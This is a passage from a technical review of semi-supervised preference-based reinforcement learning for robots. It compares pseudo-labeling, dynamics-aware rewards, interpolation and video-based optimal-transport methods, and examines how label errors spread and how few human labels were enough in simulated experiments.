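The ordinary loss flattens as the student becomes confident, but this one is linear in the reward gap g, so it pushes the gap towards A as strongly at a probability of 0.999 as at 0.6. For a soft label y, the loss becomes −(y − ½) · g, so a label of 0.6 also pushes the student towards certainty, only more slowly, and a label of exactly 0.5 has no effect. With 50-step segments and rewards between −1 and 1, the push ends only when the gap reaches its maximum of 100.

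This agrees with a theorem, cited by Kang and colleagues, that the optimal student gives one of the two answers a probability of zero. They argue from this that peer regularization counteracts the trap, since the student must choose between similar segments instead of calling them equal. But the theorem implies only that the student will be confident. If the labeling model slightly favors the wrong segment, peer regularization makes the student confident in that wrong answer.

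The argument for using the term comes from *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019), which designed it for training classifiers on unreliable labels. The paper proves that the expected loss with this term on the unreliable labels equals the expected loss on the true ones, multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two classes' error rates. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the factor is 0.6, so the training signal is weaker but still in the right direction. The method doesn't require knowing the error rates.

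The proof assumes that errors are equally likely for every example of a class. Kang and colleagues say this holds for pseudo-labels because the noise comes from the training process and is independent of the data. But their own account of the trap suggests that errors are concentrated on pairs that contain a fatal step. If most pseudo-labels for such pairs are wrong, the constant push makes the reward model worse on them. Adding the term lowered performance in the walking tasks, which Kang and colleagues attribute to weaker exploration.

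### How wrong labels add up

Suppose a person labels 400 pairs and the program draws 40,000 unlabeled pairs, the 100-to-1 ratio SURF uses for budgets under 1,000 labels. Suppose also that 30% of the unlabeled pairs pass the confidence threshold, and that 5% of those have the wrong pseudo-label. The reward model then trains on 12,000 pseudo-labels, of which 600 are wrong, more than the 400 human labels.

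The influence of the pseudo-labels depends on how the loss averages them. The table gives the total weight of each group when the loss weight λ is 1.

| Averaging | 400 human labels | 600 wrong pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages, unlabeled part over all 40,000 pairs | 1 | 0.015 |
| Separate averages, unlabeled part over the 12,000 that pass | 1 | 0.05 |
| One average over all 12,400 labels | 0.032 | 0.048 |

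SURF's formula corresponds to the first row, where the wrong pseudo-labels weigh 1.5% as much as the human labels. With a single average, they weigh 1.5 times as much as the human labels. Kang and colleagues write STRAPPER's loss both as two separate averages and as one average over the merged data, and treat the two forms as equivalent, although they are very different with these numbers.

Whether the student can correct the errors also depends on where they are. If the 600 errors are scattered among similar pairs with correct labels, the 11,400 correct pseudo-labels outnumber them 19 to 1, and the student can correct them as in the proof. But if all 600 come from the reward model preferring an arm that hovers over a button to one that presses it clumsily, few similar pairs have correct labels.

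Human labels could still fix this. Such pairs make up 1.5% of the 40,000, so 400 questions chosen at random would include about six of them. Under separate averaging and before cropping, if the model's confidence is 0.99, the six human labels that contradict it produce a gradient about 99 times as large as the 600 wrong pseudo-labels do.

SURF, however, selects pairs for human labeling by how much its three reward networks disagree, not at random. If all three confidently make the same mistake about a pair, it passes the confidence threshold for pseudo-labeling and is unlikely to be selected for human labeling. The teacher is therefore least likely to see the most damaging errors.

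### From a wrong reward to the next guesses

*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how errors spread from the reward model to the policy. Too few labels make the reward model inaccurate, and its errors distort the Q-function, the policy learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows each action. The policy then chooses worse actions. The paper calls this confirmation bias, a term that more often means a model's tendency to reinforce its own wrong guesses. The Q-function can add errors of its own by overestimating the value of actions that the robot has rarely tried, and training passes those errors back to earlier states.

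In the button example, PEBBLE's relabeling gives every stored hovering step the inflated reward, so the policy learns to hover and the robot collects more hovering clips. If these grow from 1% to 20% of the stored clips, the share of random pairs with exactly one hovering clip rises from about 2% to 32%. The same mistake can then affect about sixteen times as many pairs when the program next assigns pseudo-labels.

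A teacher who is still providing preference labels can break this cycle, but only until the label budget runs out. The reward model then stops changing, while the policy continues to exploit its errors. In offline training, the cycle ends at the policy because the policy generates no new clips.

Image classification provides more direct evidence that models reinforce their own errors. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that models trained with simple pseudo-labeling overfit to their own wrong labels. Blending pairs of training images and their labels reduced this overfitting, as did including a minimum number of labeled examples in every batch. SURF already includes labeled pairs in every update.

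*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured pseudo-label accuracy at the end of training and found that bias was worse when there were fewer labeled samples. Adding pseudo-labels from another source helped more early in training, because the model makes most of its errors then. For robots, this suggests that pseudo-labels are riskiest in the first feedback sessions, although robot data change as the policy changes, unlike the image classes in this study.

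### Deciding which guesses to trust

In the invented case, the errors come from overconfidence. A well-calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, would get at most 1% of the answers above a 0.99 threshold wrong, or at most 120 errors instead of 600.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses people's labels to calibrate confidence. The method is for language models and learns a separate reward for each user. It takes the responses that the user has already judged and fits a rising curve from reward score to the chance of being the preferred response. An unlabeled response gets a pseudo-label only if the curve clearly indicates whether the user would prefer it. The method also resets the reward model to random weights before each new round, so errors carry over only through the labels. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023), a paper on matching entries across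 knowledge graphs, lists such resets and adaptive thresholds among the known remedies from computer vision.

Xu and colleagues found that, for users whose labels were part of the main training, unlabeled responses reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points. When they added a term that centres the two scores of each labeled pair around zero, the same kind of data raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. PerSPL needs the term to make scores comparable, because it compares single responses to different prompts and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix the zero point of their scores. SURF doesn't need the term because it only compares the two segments of a pair.

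In a separate test, in which 20% of the labels were deliberately wrong, unlabeled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same text generators as the labeled ones, but only 0.7 when they all came from other generators. This test is closer to the situation of a robot whose behaviour changes.

Calibration is difficult with a small label budget. PerSPL fits its calibration curve to the same labels that train the reward model. A large reward network can fit 100 labels almost perfectly, so the curve would make it look almost always right. Labels kept out of training give a fairer test, but the model would have to predict about 300 of them without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, and many budgets contain fewer labels than that. A threshold of 0.99 can therefore work on a robot with 100 labels, but no one can check that the pseudo-labels it accepts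 are 99% accurate.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents SSPO, which is also for language models and labels single responses as winning or losing. The paper proves that if the rewards of the winners and losers in the labeled pairs each cluster tightly around their averages, and the averages are far enough apart, some threshold separates every winner from every loser with high probability. For 400 pairs, a 95% guarantee and a spread of 1 in each set, the theorem requires the averages to be 8.8 apart. It thus applies to a reward model that has already separated the labeled responses almost perfectly, and it doesn't guarantee that the labels of new responses are correct.

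SSPO estimates the two distributions from the labeled data and picks the threshold with the smallest estimated error. This would transfer badly to robot clips, because whether a clip wins depends on the clip it is compared with. A clumsy walk beats a fall but loses to a good walk, so winners and losers overlap. SSPO's schedule is more useful. It starts with all the weight on human labels and gradually shifts it to pseudo-labels, which suits the finding that early guesses are the worst. By default, though, the weight on human labels can fall to their share of the data, which would be about 1% with 400 labeled pairs and 40,000 unlabeled ones.

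Agreement over time is another possible test. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, use it for robots, but in imitation learning, where a person takes over and corrects the robot's actions. Their method, SeRA, computes what later versions of the policy would have done in situations the robot met earlier. It accepts the newest version's action only if the versions roughly agree. When a real robot picked tomatoes, SeRA succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 40% for a method that used the same human feedback but not the earlier experience.

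Li and colleagues warn that successive versions can share an error. SeRA therefore counts any action as good if it is no further from the accepted action than the robot's original action was, rather than training the policy to copy the accepted action exactly. A similar method for preferences could accept a pseudo-label only when reward models from several feedback sessions agree, and then require a modest lead for the winner instead of near-certainty. This might work better than comparing SURF's three networks, which all learn from the same labels at the same time, but SeRA's experiments don't test this.

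### Smoothing against sharpening

SEER, a method by Bai and colleagues for preference-based learning in simulated robots and games, softens the human labels and uses no pseudo-labels. It changes the winner's label from 1 to 1 − λ and the loser's from 0 to λ. Here λ is the amount of smoothing, not SURF's loss weight. Fitting an unsmoothed label perfectly would require an infinite gap between the winner's and loser's predicted rewards. With smoothing, the best gap is ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 for a λ of 0.05. Training then puts less pressure on the reward model to exaggerate small differences to fit a few labels.

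SEER also limits overestimation of untried actions when it trains the policy. It computes a second, cautious Q-function using only actions from the stored data and keeps the policy close to the one derived from that function. This doesn't correct the reward model, because both Q-functions use the same learned rewards.

Label smoothing works against entropy minimization, which pushes predictions towards certainty. At a λ of 0.05, the best prediction for a labeled pair is 0.95, so an unlabeled pair would rarely pass SURF's threshold of 0.99 unless its difference in quality was much larger. Peer regularization would cancel the smoothing. It turns a label of 0.95 into a constant push of strength 0.45, compared with 0.5 for an unsmoothed label, and the gap in predicted reward again grows without a natural stopping point.

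Which of the two is better depends on the teacher. An error-free scripted teacher always has a definite answer, so sharpening a correct guess brings the model closer to that answer. A person sometimes picks the wrong clip or has no clear preference, and a model trained to be confident will fit these answers as closely as considered ones.

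## Using unlabeled clips without relying on the reward model's own guesses

In SURF and STRAPPER, the reward model generates its own pseudo-labels, so its mistakes enter its training data. Other methods use the effects of the robot's actions, a single assumption about the quality of all the data, interpolation between two labeled clips, or a video network trained on something else. These methods depend less on the reward model's predictions, or not at all, but each relies instead on an assumption that can be wrong.

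### Learning what follows an action

An ordinary reward network trains only on clips that the teacher has judged. With 50 labels and 50-step segments, that is at most 5,000 steps out of the hundreds of thousands the robot stores. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, use the remaining steps to train the network on what actions lead to. This needs no labels, because the stored data already contain the state that followed each action. Their method, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), works like this:

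1. One small network turns the state into a vector and another does the same for the action. A third combines the two vectors into a shared representation.
2. A deliberately simple function, such as a single linear layer, predicts the next state's vector from the shared representation.
3. Training compares the prediction with the vector of the state that really came next, and adjusts the networks. It uses every stored transition.
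4. A linear layer turns the shared representation into a reward, and the teacher's labels train it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The program runs the prediction training before it picks the next pairs for the teacher. Because the prediction function is simple, the shared representation has to contain the information about what happens next. Two actions with the same outcome should then get similar representations and similar rewards, so the model can also learn something about one from a label on the other. This helps if people judge outcomes rather than the exact joint movements that produced them, as Metcalf and colleagues think they probably do.

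They tried two losses for step 3. The simpler one is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the actual one. A network that gives every state the same vector predicts the next state perfectly and reaches the lowest possible loss, −1, but its representation is useless. REED blocks the gradient through the target vector to discourage this. The results table still marks this version "Collapses" on two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, with both 2,500 and 10,000 labels. The network probably learned to give every state the same vector. The other loss is contrastive, meaning that the network has to pick out the true next state from other candidates. With 255 other candidates, a network that gave every state the same vector would have a loss of ln 255, or about 5.5, so collapsing no longer minimizes the loss. This version didn't collapse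 on either task.

Metcalf and colleagues also found that neither the changed network design nor simply having an extra training task explained the gains. An extra task based on altered images didn't bring the same improvement, which supports the idea that the gains come from learning the dynamics.

The features that are easiest to predict may not be the ones people care about. Suppose a robot grips a cup slightly too hard. For many steps the cup moves exactly as it would in a gentle grip, so the two grips get almost the same representation and almost the same reward. The teacher's labels also train the shared networks, so enough labels could separate the grips, but REED is meant for cases with few labels. This failure is still milder than a wrong pseudo-label, because REED adds no preference labels of its own. It makes some distinctions harder to learn without pushing the reward in the wrong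 direction.

### Assuming that unlabeled clips are good

In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) raise a different objection to SURF, that it discards the predicted rewards behind a prediction when it turns that prediction into a hard label. Their method adjusts the rewards of unlabeled clips directly, assuming that a person would like any clip the teacher hasn't been asked about.

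The method takes an unlabeled clip U and a labeled pair with winner W and loser L. It writes the predicted rewards of each clip as a list with one number per step, r(U), r(W) and r(L), and uses a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, ‖r(U) − r(W)‖² − ‖r(U) − r(L)‖ + m).

The bars stand for the distance between two lists, and m is a margin. As printed, the formula squares only the first distance. The loss is zero when U's rewards are close enough to the winner's and far enough from the loser's.

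Suppose the clips are 50 steps long and the model predicts a reward of 0.5 per step for the winner W, 0 for the loser L and 0.1 for the unlabeled clip U. The first term is 50 × 0.4², which is 8, and the second is about 0.7, so the loss is 7.3 plus the margin. Training reduces the loss by raising U's rewards towards W's, whether U shows a decent walk or the same fall as L. Unless the program holds W's rewards fixed, training also lowers them towards U's.

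The assumption is least accurate at the start of training, when nearly everything the robot does is bad, and becomes more accurate as the policy improves. The labels partly correct the error, because the ordinary preference loss keeps pushing L's predicted reward below W's, and unlabeled clips that resemble L share its states. But the two losses then push the predicted rewards for those states in opposite directions.

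Comparing rewards step by step can also penalize a correct reward model when clips succeed at different times. Suppose the model correctly gives a reward of 1 when the robot presses a button and 0 at every other step. The winner presses it at step 10, the unlabeled clip at step 40, and the loser never does. The squared distance between the rewards of the two successful clips is 2, while the distance between those of the unlabeled clip and the loser is 1. The loss is therefore positive, and training will change the model even though it was correct. This doesn't happen with steady walking, because the reward is much the same at every step.

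The second loss that Verma and colleagues add trains the reward network's last hidden layer on pairs of states from the same recent trajectory, so that the squared distance between the two states' vectors matches the number of actions between them. This requires no judgment of which behavior is better. Like REED, it structures the representation according to how the robot moves through the world, but it is poorly suited to repetitive motion. If a gait repeats every 25 steps, two states one cycle apart are almost identical, yet the loss pushes their vectors toward a squared distance of 25.

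The total loss weights the preference term at 1, the triplet term at 0.5 and the distance term at 3, which brings the three to a similar scale. Using either added loss alone beat PEBBLE in both tasks tested, walking on four legs and sweeping an object into a hole, and using both worked best. Two tasks are weak evidence for the method, because its main assumption is so often false.

### Assuming that poor data are poor

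Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, make nearly the opposite assumption, but only about data they have reason to think are bad. Their method, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), gives every step of such data the lowest reward the task allows, which is zero in their walking tasks. This is a label for a single step and not a preference between two clips, so the Bradley-Terry model plays no part in it. The procedure has five steps:

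1. Let the robot act at random and store 50,000 transitions.
2. Label all of them with the minimum reward.
3. Train the reward model to reproduce that number, by minimizing the squared error.
4. Put the same data in the policy learner's memory, and let the robot act and learn for a while.
5. Start the usual feedback sessions, with PEBBLE or another preference-based method.

Step 4 changes the robot's behaviour before the teacher sees any of it. Otherwise, the teacher's first answers might be about flailing that the reward model has already learned to score low.

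Muslimani and Taylor assume that the true reward at every step of the poor data is within a small amount of the minimum. Checking this requires the true reward, so they rely on the data's origin instead. The true reward is available in simulation, and in the DMControl tasks they plotted, a random policy's true rewards were close to zero.

In another test, they broke this assumption by giving SDP data from a fully trained Cheetah policy, which the method labels as worthless, and SDP failed. Performance also suffered on Walker-walk when they froze the zero labels throughout training. Normally PEBBLE's relabeling overwrites these labels, so an early mistake can fade as the teacher's answers come in. Unlike a pseudo-label that the model keeps confirming, the zeros shape only the start of training.

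Muslimani and Taylor tested two simpler ways to make the reward model output zero. Setting all the network's weights to zero gave much worse results than training it on real states, possibly because such networks are hard to train. Training it to output zero on random numbers instead of real states also did worse, which suggests that the network has to learn what bad behaviour looks like for this robot. Storing the poor data with zero rewards and then running PEBBLE, without training the reward model on the data, reached about a quarter of SDP's final score on Walker-walk.

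The data can come from another task with the same robot. For Walker-walk, Muslimani and Taylor used recordings from a partly trained standing policy, which had reached 15–20% of a trained policy's score, and got results similar to those with random Walker-walk data. Reusing data this way is convenient but riskier than using random data, because a partly trained standing policy will sometimes keep the robot upright, which is part of walking. Random data can also contain useful moments, such as when an arm touches the handle of a drawer it is supposed to open. SDP initially assigns zero reward to all these moments, and the teacher's labels then have to raise it.

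### New pairs between labeled ones

The three methods so far add a training task or an assumption about single clips. *SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024) instead makes new labeled pairs from old ones. It trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a clip into a short list of numbers, called its latent vector, and rebuilds the clip from them. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the method moves their latent vectors slightly towards each other, for example by a tenth of the distance, and keeps the label for the new pair.

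The method assumes that the preferred clip stays preferred when the difference between the two clips shrinks slightly. This would always hold if the reward changed evenly along the line between the clips, so that a gap of 5 would shrink to 4.5 but never reverse. Real rewards, however, can change abruptly. Suppose a robot passes half a metre to the left of a person in one clip and a metre and a half to the right, but more slowly, in another, and the teacher prefers the faster pass. If moving between the latent vectors also moves the path, then a quarter of the way from the first clip to the second, the robot drives into the person. Small steps make a reversed preference less likely, but they also produce pairs that are closer to the originals and so add less.

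SEQUEL still depends partly on the reward model, because it uses reward estimates to avoid new pairs whose predicted preference is too uncertain. It depends on the model less than SURF does, because the preference label for each new pair comes from a person's label and the reward estimates only help select which pairs to use.

*Improving sample efficiency of reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a thesis by one of SEQUEL's co-authors, notes that interpolation requires no extra work from people but can't add information missing from their preferences, such as which part of a clip mattered. The thesis therefore also introduces highlights, in which a person marks the good and bad parts of a clip. Highlights would directly address the collision example in STRAPPER's objection, but each answer would take more work.

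### Matching clips by how they look

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, return to pseudo-labels but take them from outside the reward model. Their method, VOTP, compares unlabeled clips with labeled ones on video and carries the preferences across. It learns offline, and in the main experiments it starts with ten labeled pairs:

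1. A pretrained video network called S3D turns every clip into a vector. S3D learned from HowTo100M, a large collection of videos of everyday human activities, and VOTP doesn't retrain it.
2. The program draws one unlabeled pair and measures the distance from each of its two clips to each of the 20 labeled clips.
3. It matches the labeled clips to the two unlabeled ones by optimal transport.
4. It computes a preference score from the matching and keeps the pair only if the score is far enough from zero.
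5. After repeating this for 10,000 pairs on D4RL or 50,000 on Meta-World, it trains a reward model on the labeled and pseudo-labeled pairs together. Offline policy learning then proceeds as usual.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material with the least total work. Each labeled clip is like a heap of sand, and each unlabeled clip is like a hole. Each of the 20 heaps holds 1/20 of the sand, and each of the two holes takes half. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance between the two clips' vectors. The transport plan μ fills both holes exactly with the least total work, and μ(i, u) is the amount that goes from labeled clip i to unlabeled clip u. In practice, VOTP uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which solves the problem quickly by adding a term that spreads the sand a little more evenly.

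### The preference score

Let C(i, j) be −1 if the teacher preferred labeled clip i to clip j, +1 if the teacher preferred j to i, and 0 for a tie or for clips that the teacher never compared. For unlabeled clips u and v, the score is

S(u, v) = sum over all i and j of C(i, j) · [μ(i, u) · μ(j, v) − μ(i, v) · μ(j, u)].

The first product is large when i matches u and j matches v, and the second is large when i matches v and j matches u. A negative score means u is better, and a positive score means v is better.

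The transported amounts are small, so the raw score is small too. VOTP divides the score by its largest possible value, which is the number of nonzero entries in C divided by N², where N is the number of labeled clips. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Take the smallest case, with one labeled pair whose first clip the teacher preferred. Then C(1, 2) = −1 and C(2, 1) = 1. Suppose the transport plan is

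| | Unlabeled clip u | Unlabeled clip v |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled clip 1 (winner) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Labeled clip 2 (loser) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For i = 1 and j = 2, the term is −1 · (0.4 · 0.4 − 0.1 · 0.1) = −0.15. For i = 2 and j = 1, it is 1 · (0.1 · 0.1 − 0.4 · 0.4) = −0.15. The score is their sum, −0.30. C has two nonzero entries and N² is 4, so the maximum is 0.5 and the normalized score is −0.6. The pseudo-label is u, the unlabeled clip that looks more like the winner.

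VOTP accepts this label if the size of the score, 0.6, is at least the preference threshold. Pairs below the threshold count as ties in the formula, but the program leaves them out of the reward model's training. The threshold isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with SURF's 0.99. Luu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 for the D4RL robots, 0.35 to 0.45 for Meta-World and 0.6 on a physical arm.

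### What the score leaves out

VOTP labels one unlabeled pair at a time, and with only two unlabeled clips the formula becomes much simpler. All of a labeled clip's sand goes to either u or v. Let a(i) be the share of clip i's sand that goes to u. Then μ(i, u) = a(i)/N and μ(i, v) = (1 − a(i))/N, and the square bracket reduces to (a(i) − a(j))/N². After normalization,

score = average over the labeled pairs of [a(loser) − a(winner)].

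In the example, the loser sends 20% of its sand to u and the winner 80%, which gives −0.6 again.

So the score depends only on the winners' average share and the losers' average share, not on which winner beat which loser. Since u takes exactly half the sand, either average determines the score if there are no ties. For example, a score of −0.4 means that 70% of the winners' sand goes to u.

This loses information when the same kind of behaviour wins one comparison and loses another. Suppose the teacher preferred a good walk to a clumsy walk, and another clumsy walk to a fall. The program then has to label a new good walk against a new clumsy one, which is the same kind of comparison the teacher made first. The labeled good walk goes to the new good walk, and both labeled clumsy walks go to the new clumsy one, which is then full. The fall must go to the new good walk, even if it looks equally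 unlike both. Each new clip has now received one winner and one loser, so the score is zero and the program drops the pair. Sinkhorn's smoothing would leave a slight preference for the new good walk, perhaps too slight to pass the threshold.

The human labels also have little direct influence on the reward model. VOTP merges the labeled and pseudo-labeled pairs into one dataset. If 3,000 of 10,000 unlabeled pairs pass the threshold, the ten human labels make up only 0.3% of the training data, so the teacher influences the reward model almost entirely through the transport plan. Reversing one of the ten labels can shift a score by up to 0.2, which equals the threshold used on D4RL.

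In SURF, the reward model's errors can enter the pseudo-labels it then trains on. VOTP avoids this by assigning all the pseudo-labels before it trains the reward model. However, this also means the model can't correct wrong pseudo-labels as it improves.

### Transport against simple similarity

Luu and colleagues compared optimal transport with three simpler ways of using the same video vectors. The first gave an unlabeled pair the label of the most similar labeled pair. The second averaged all the preferred clips into one vector and all the rejected clips into another, then compared new clips with the two averages. The third averaged all the labels, weighted by similarity. Optimal transport did clearly better than all three. The second method did worse than using the most similar pair, and they suggest that averaging blurs the fine differences between clips. The weighted average of labels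 beat the most similar pair on some tasks but was less stable than optimal transport.

The advantage probably comes from the rule that one unlabeled clip must be matched with the labeled winner and the other with the loser. Suppose the winner is at a distance of 1 from unlabeled clip u and 3 from unlabeled clip v, while the loser is at 2 from u and 3 from v. Both labeled clips are closer to u, so matching each to its nearest unlabeled clip would pair both with u and wouldn't show whether u or v is better. Optimal transport can't match both with u. Matching the winner with u and the loser with v gives a total distance of 1 + 3 = 4, while the reverse gives 3 + 2 = 5, so u is matched with the winner. The rule therefore depends on relative rather than absolute similarity, which suits preferences because they are also relative. It also matches one unlabeled clip with the winner and the other with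 the loser when the two are equally good, which is why the method needs a threshold.

The choice of distance mattered little. Averaged over six tasks, Euclidean distance scored 71.3 and cosine distance 70.7.

### Video against image encoders

The choice of encoder mattered more. Luu and colleagues replaced S3D with two other video networks, VideoCLIP and InternVideo, and with two image networks, R3M and CLIP. The video networks generally did better, especially on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and on opening a door. This makes sense because a single frame of a robot leaning forward could come from a stride or a fall. But the networks also differ in their training data and design, so motion may not explain the whole gap. S3D, with 31 million parameters, did about as well as VideoCLIP, with 208 million, and InternVideo, with 478 million.

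Another test gave only the unlabeled clips different lighting, different table and floor textures, or moving video backgrounds. Average success at opening a door and opening a drawer was 77.6% without these changes and between 73.6% and 81.6% with them. In these simulated tasks, the reward model and the policy use the robot's state rather than images, so the changes could only make the pseudo-labels worse, and they evidently did not do so by much.

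### Better labels or more of them

Raising the preference threshold generally improved performance, but on Hopper's medium-replay data the highest setting did slightly worse than the second highest. Rendering clips as video takes time, so the set of unlabeled pairs has a fixed size, and a higher threshold leaves fewer of them to train on.

A low threshold could accept many pairs whose clips don't differ in quality. Suppose two unlabeled clips differ only in ways unrelated to quality. Exact transport would then divide the ten winners and ten losers between them roughly at random, ten to each clip. By a rough calculation, about 66% of such pairs would score at least 0.2 in one direction or the other, and 18% would score at least 0.4. Sinkhorn's smoothing pulls scores towards zero, so the real proportions should be lower.

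Random errors of this kind would partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a shared error would not. All the pseudo-labels depend on the same 20 clips, so if the arm happens to start further left in seven of the ten winning clips, every pseudo-label is biased toward clips where the arm starts further left. Drawing more unlabeled pairs doesn't reduce this bias; only more labels would.

Luu and colleagues tuned the threshold within the range of scores their unlabeled pairs produced. A user with a new task can see that range too, but choosing the best value within it is hard for the same reason that tuning SURF's loss weight is hard on a real robot.

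They also counted how often the pseudo-labels agreed with the scripted teacher, leaving out ties.

| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 90.3% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 98.8% |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 93.6% |
| Opening a door | 93.1% |
| Opening a drawer | 97.4% |
| Sliding a plate | 95.2% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 67.0% |

Six of the seven figures are high for only ten labels. The seventh is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and Luu and colleagues don't explain why. The policy for that task still beat the labels-only baseline, perhaps because many of the errors were on pairs of nearly equal quality. Such errors do less harm but are counted the same as any others.

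### Dependence on the video network

Luu and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the video network can pass into the learned reward and then into the policy, and they advise evaluating such policies carefully before using them where safety matters. The network measures how similar clips are without using any information about the task. S3D was trained on videos of people cooking, repairing and cleaning, filmed from a few metres away. It should distinguish reaching for a handle from waving past it, but it is much less certain that it can distinguish a gripper that touches a button from one that stops three millimetres short. Luu and colleagues say better representations could help with precision manipulation.

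STRAPPER's similarity trap applies more directly here than to cropping. VOTP reduces each clip to a single vector, and a drive that ends in a collision may have almost the same vector as one that doesn't, so both would be matched to the same labeled clips. If the network ignores the difference altogether, the score for that pair is near zero and the threshold harmlessly removes it. Comparing the colliding car with the crooked but careful one does cause harm, because the collision clip resembles the straight drives that won earlier comparisons and so gets a wrong label with a score large enough to pass the threshold.

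More human labels would only partly help. In SURF, a label that contradicts the reward model changes the model, which can learn to detect the collision. In VOTP, a new label changes the list of winners and losers but not the video network, so two clips that look alike to the network still will. Pseudo-labeling also takes longer with more human labels. Producing 10,000 pseudo-labels one at a time took about nine seconds with 10 human labels and an hour with 500, though processing 100 pairs at once cut the hour to under seven minutes.

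## Experiments with a perfect simulated teacher: how few labels were enough

A scripted teacher that never errs can answer any number of questions, so researchers can repeat a task with different label budgets and see when performance drops. Sufficient budgets range from ten labels to 10,000 or more. Much of this variation comes from differences in the task, the data and the measure of success, and only part from the reward-learning method.

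### SURF against PEBBLE in 2022

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks, with the same number of labels for both methods and five runs of each. SURF did better on all nine tasks. On four of the six Meta-World tasks, it matched SAC trained on the true reward, which they treat as the upper limit for both methods.

The clearest result is for opening a window, where SURF succeeded in nearly every attempt with 400 labels and PEBBLE in about half. Park and colleagues say PEBBLE needs 2,500 labels to do as well, about six times as many. They took this figure from PEBBLE's own paper and didn't run PEBBLE with larger budgets. The figure shows that 2,500 labels were enough, but PEBBLE might have needed only 1,000, in which case SURF saved 60% of the labels rather than 84%.

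Answering 400 questions takes less than half an hour, but the teacher has to be available for much longer, because the questions come in 40 sessions of ten, one every 5,000 steps, spread over about 200,000 steps.

On Walker-walk, Park and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. SURF beat PEBBLE at every budget, and its lead was largest at 50 and 100, as one would expect if pseudo-labels make up for missing labels. In a separate test with camera images as input, 200 labels were enough for SURF to perform about as well as the same policy learner with the true reward.

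Nearly all of these results are learning curves with a shaded band for the standard deviation, so it is easier to see which method performed best than by how much.

### Reruns with ten seeds

Metcalf and colleagues later ran PEBBLE, SURF and their own method, REED, ten times each and published the scores. They divided each policy's performance by that of SAC trained on the true reward at the same point in training, then averaged this ratio over the whole run. A policy that learns more slowly than SAC therefore scores below 1 even if it ends up as good, and one that learns faster can score above 1.

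| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, cosine loss | REED, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
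| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

The standard deviations across runs are between about 0.1 and 0.3. The 0.83 for contrastive REED on Quadruped-walk comes from the appendix. The paper's main table instead gives REED 0.31 and another method, Meta-Reward-Net, 0.83, with the same standard deviation that the appendix gives for REED. The two numbers were probably swapped.

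On Walker-walk, SURF led PEBBLE by 0.26 with 50 labels but by only 0.04 with 500, which agrees with Park and colleagues' sweep. On Cheetah-run, SURF scored about the same with 500 labels as with 50, while PEBBLE rose from 0.35 to 0.86. The gap between them at 500 labels is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The pseudo-labels may have hurt a reward model that already had enough real labels. Metcalf and colleagues also kept SURF's published settings, which may not suit training with 500 labels.

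According to the abstract, REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on all three locomotion tasks. Against PEBBLE, the average scores support this only on Quadruped-walk. On Walker-walk, the better version of REED scored 0.66 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.74 with 500. On Cheetah-run, the scores were 0.70 and 0.86. The scores vary too much for ten runs to rule out that the methods perform equally well, but this doesn't show that they do.

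Results at the budgets in between give a better estimate of the saving. On Walker-walk, contrastive REED passed PEBBLE's 500-label score with 100 labels, a fivefold saving. On Cheetah-run, neither version reached PEBBLE's 500-label score with 200 labels. On Quadruped-walk, 50 labels were enough, but contrastive REED scored lower with 100 labels (0.67) than with 50 (0.83). More correct labels shouldn't make a method worse, so a difference of 0.16 between two budgets can easily be noise.

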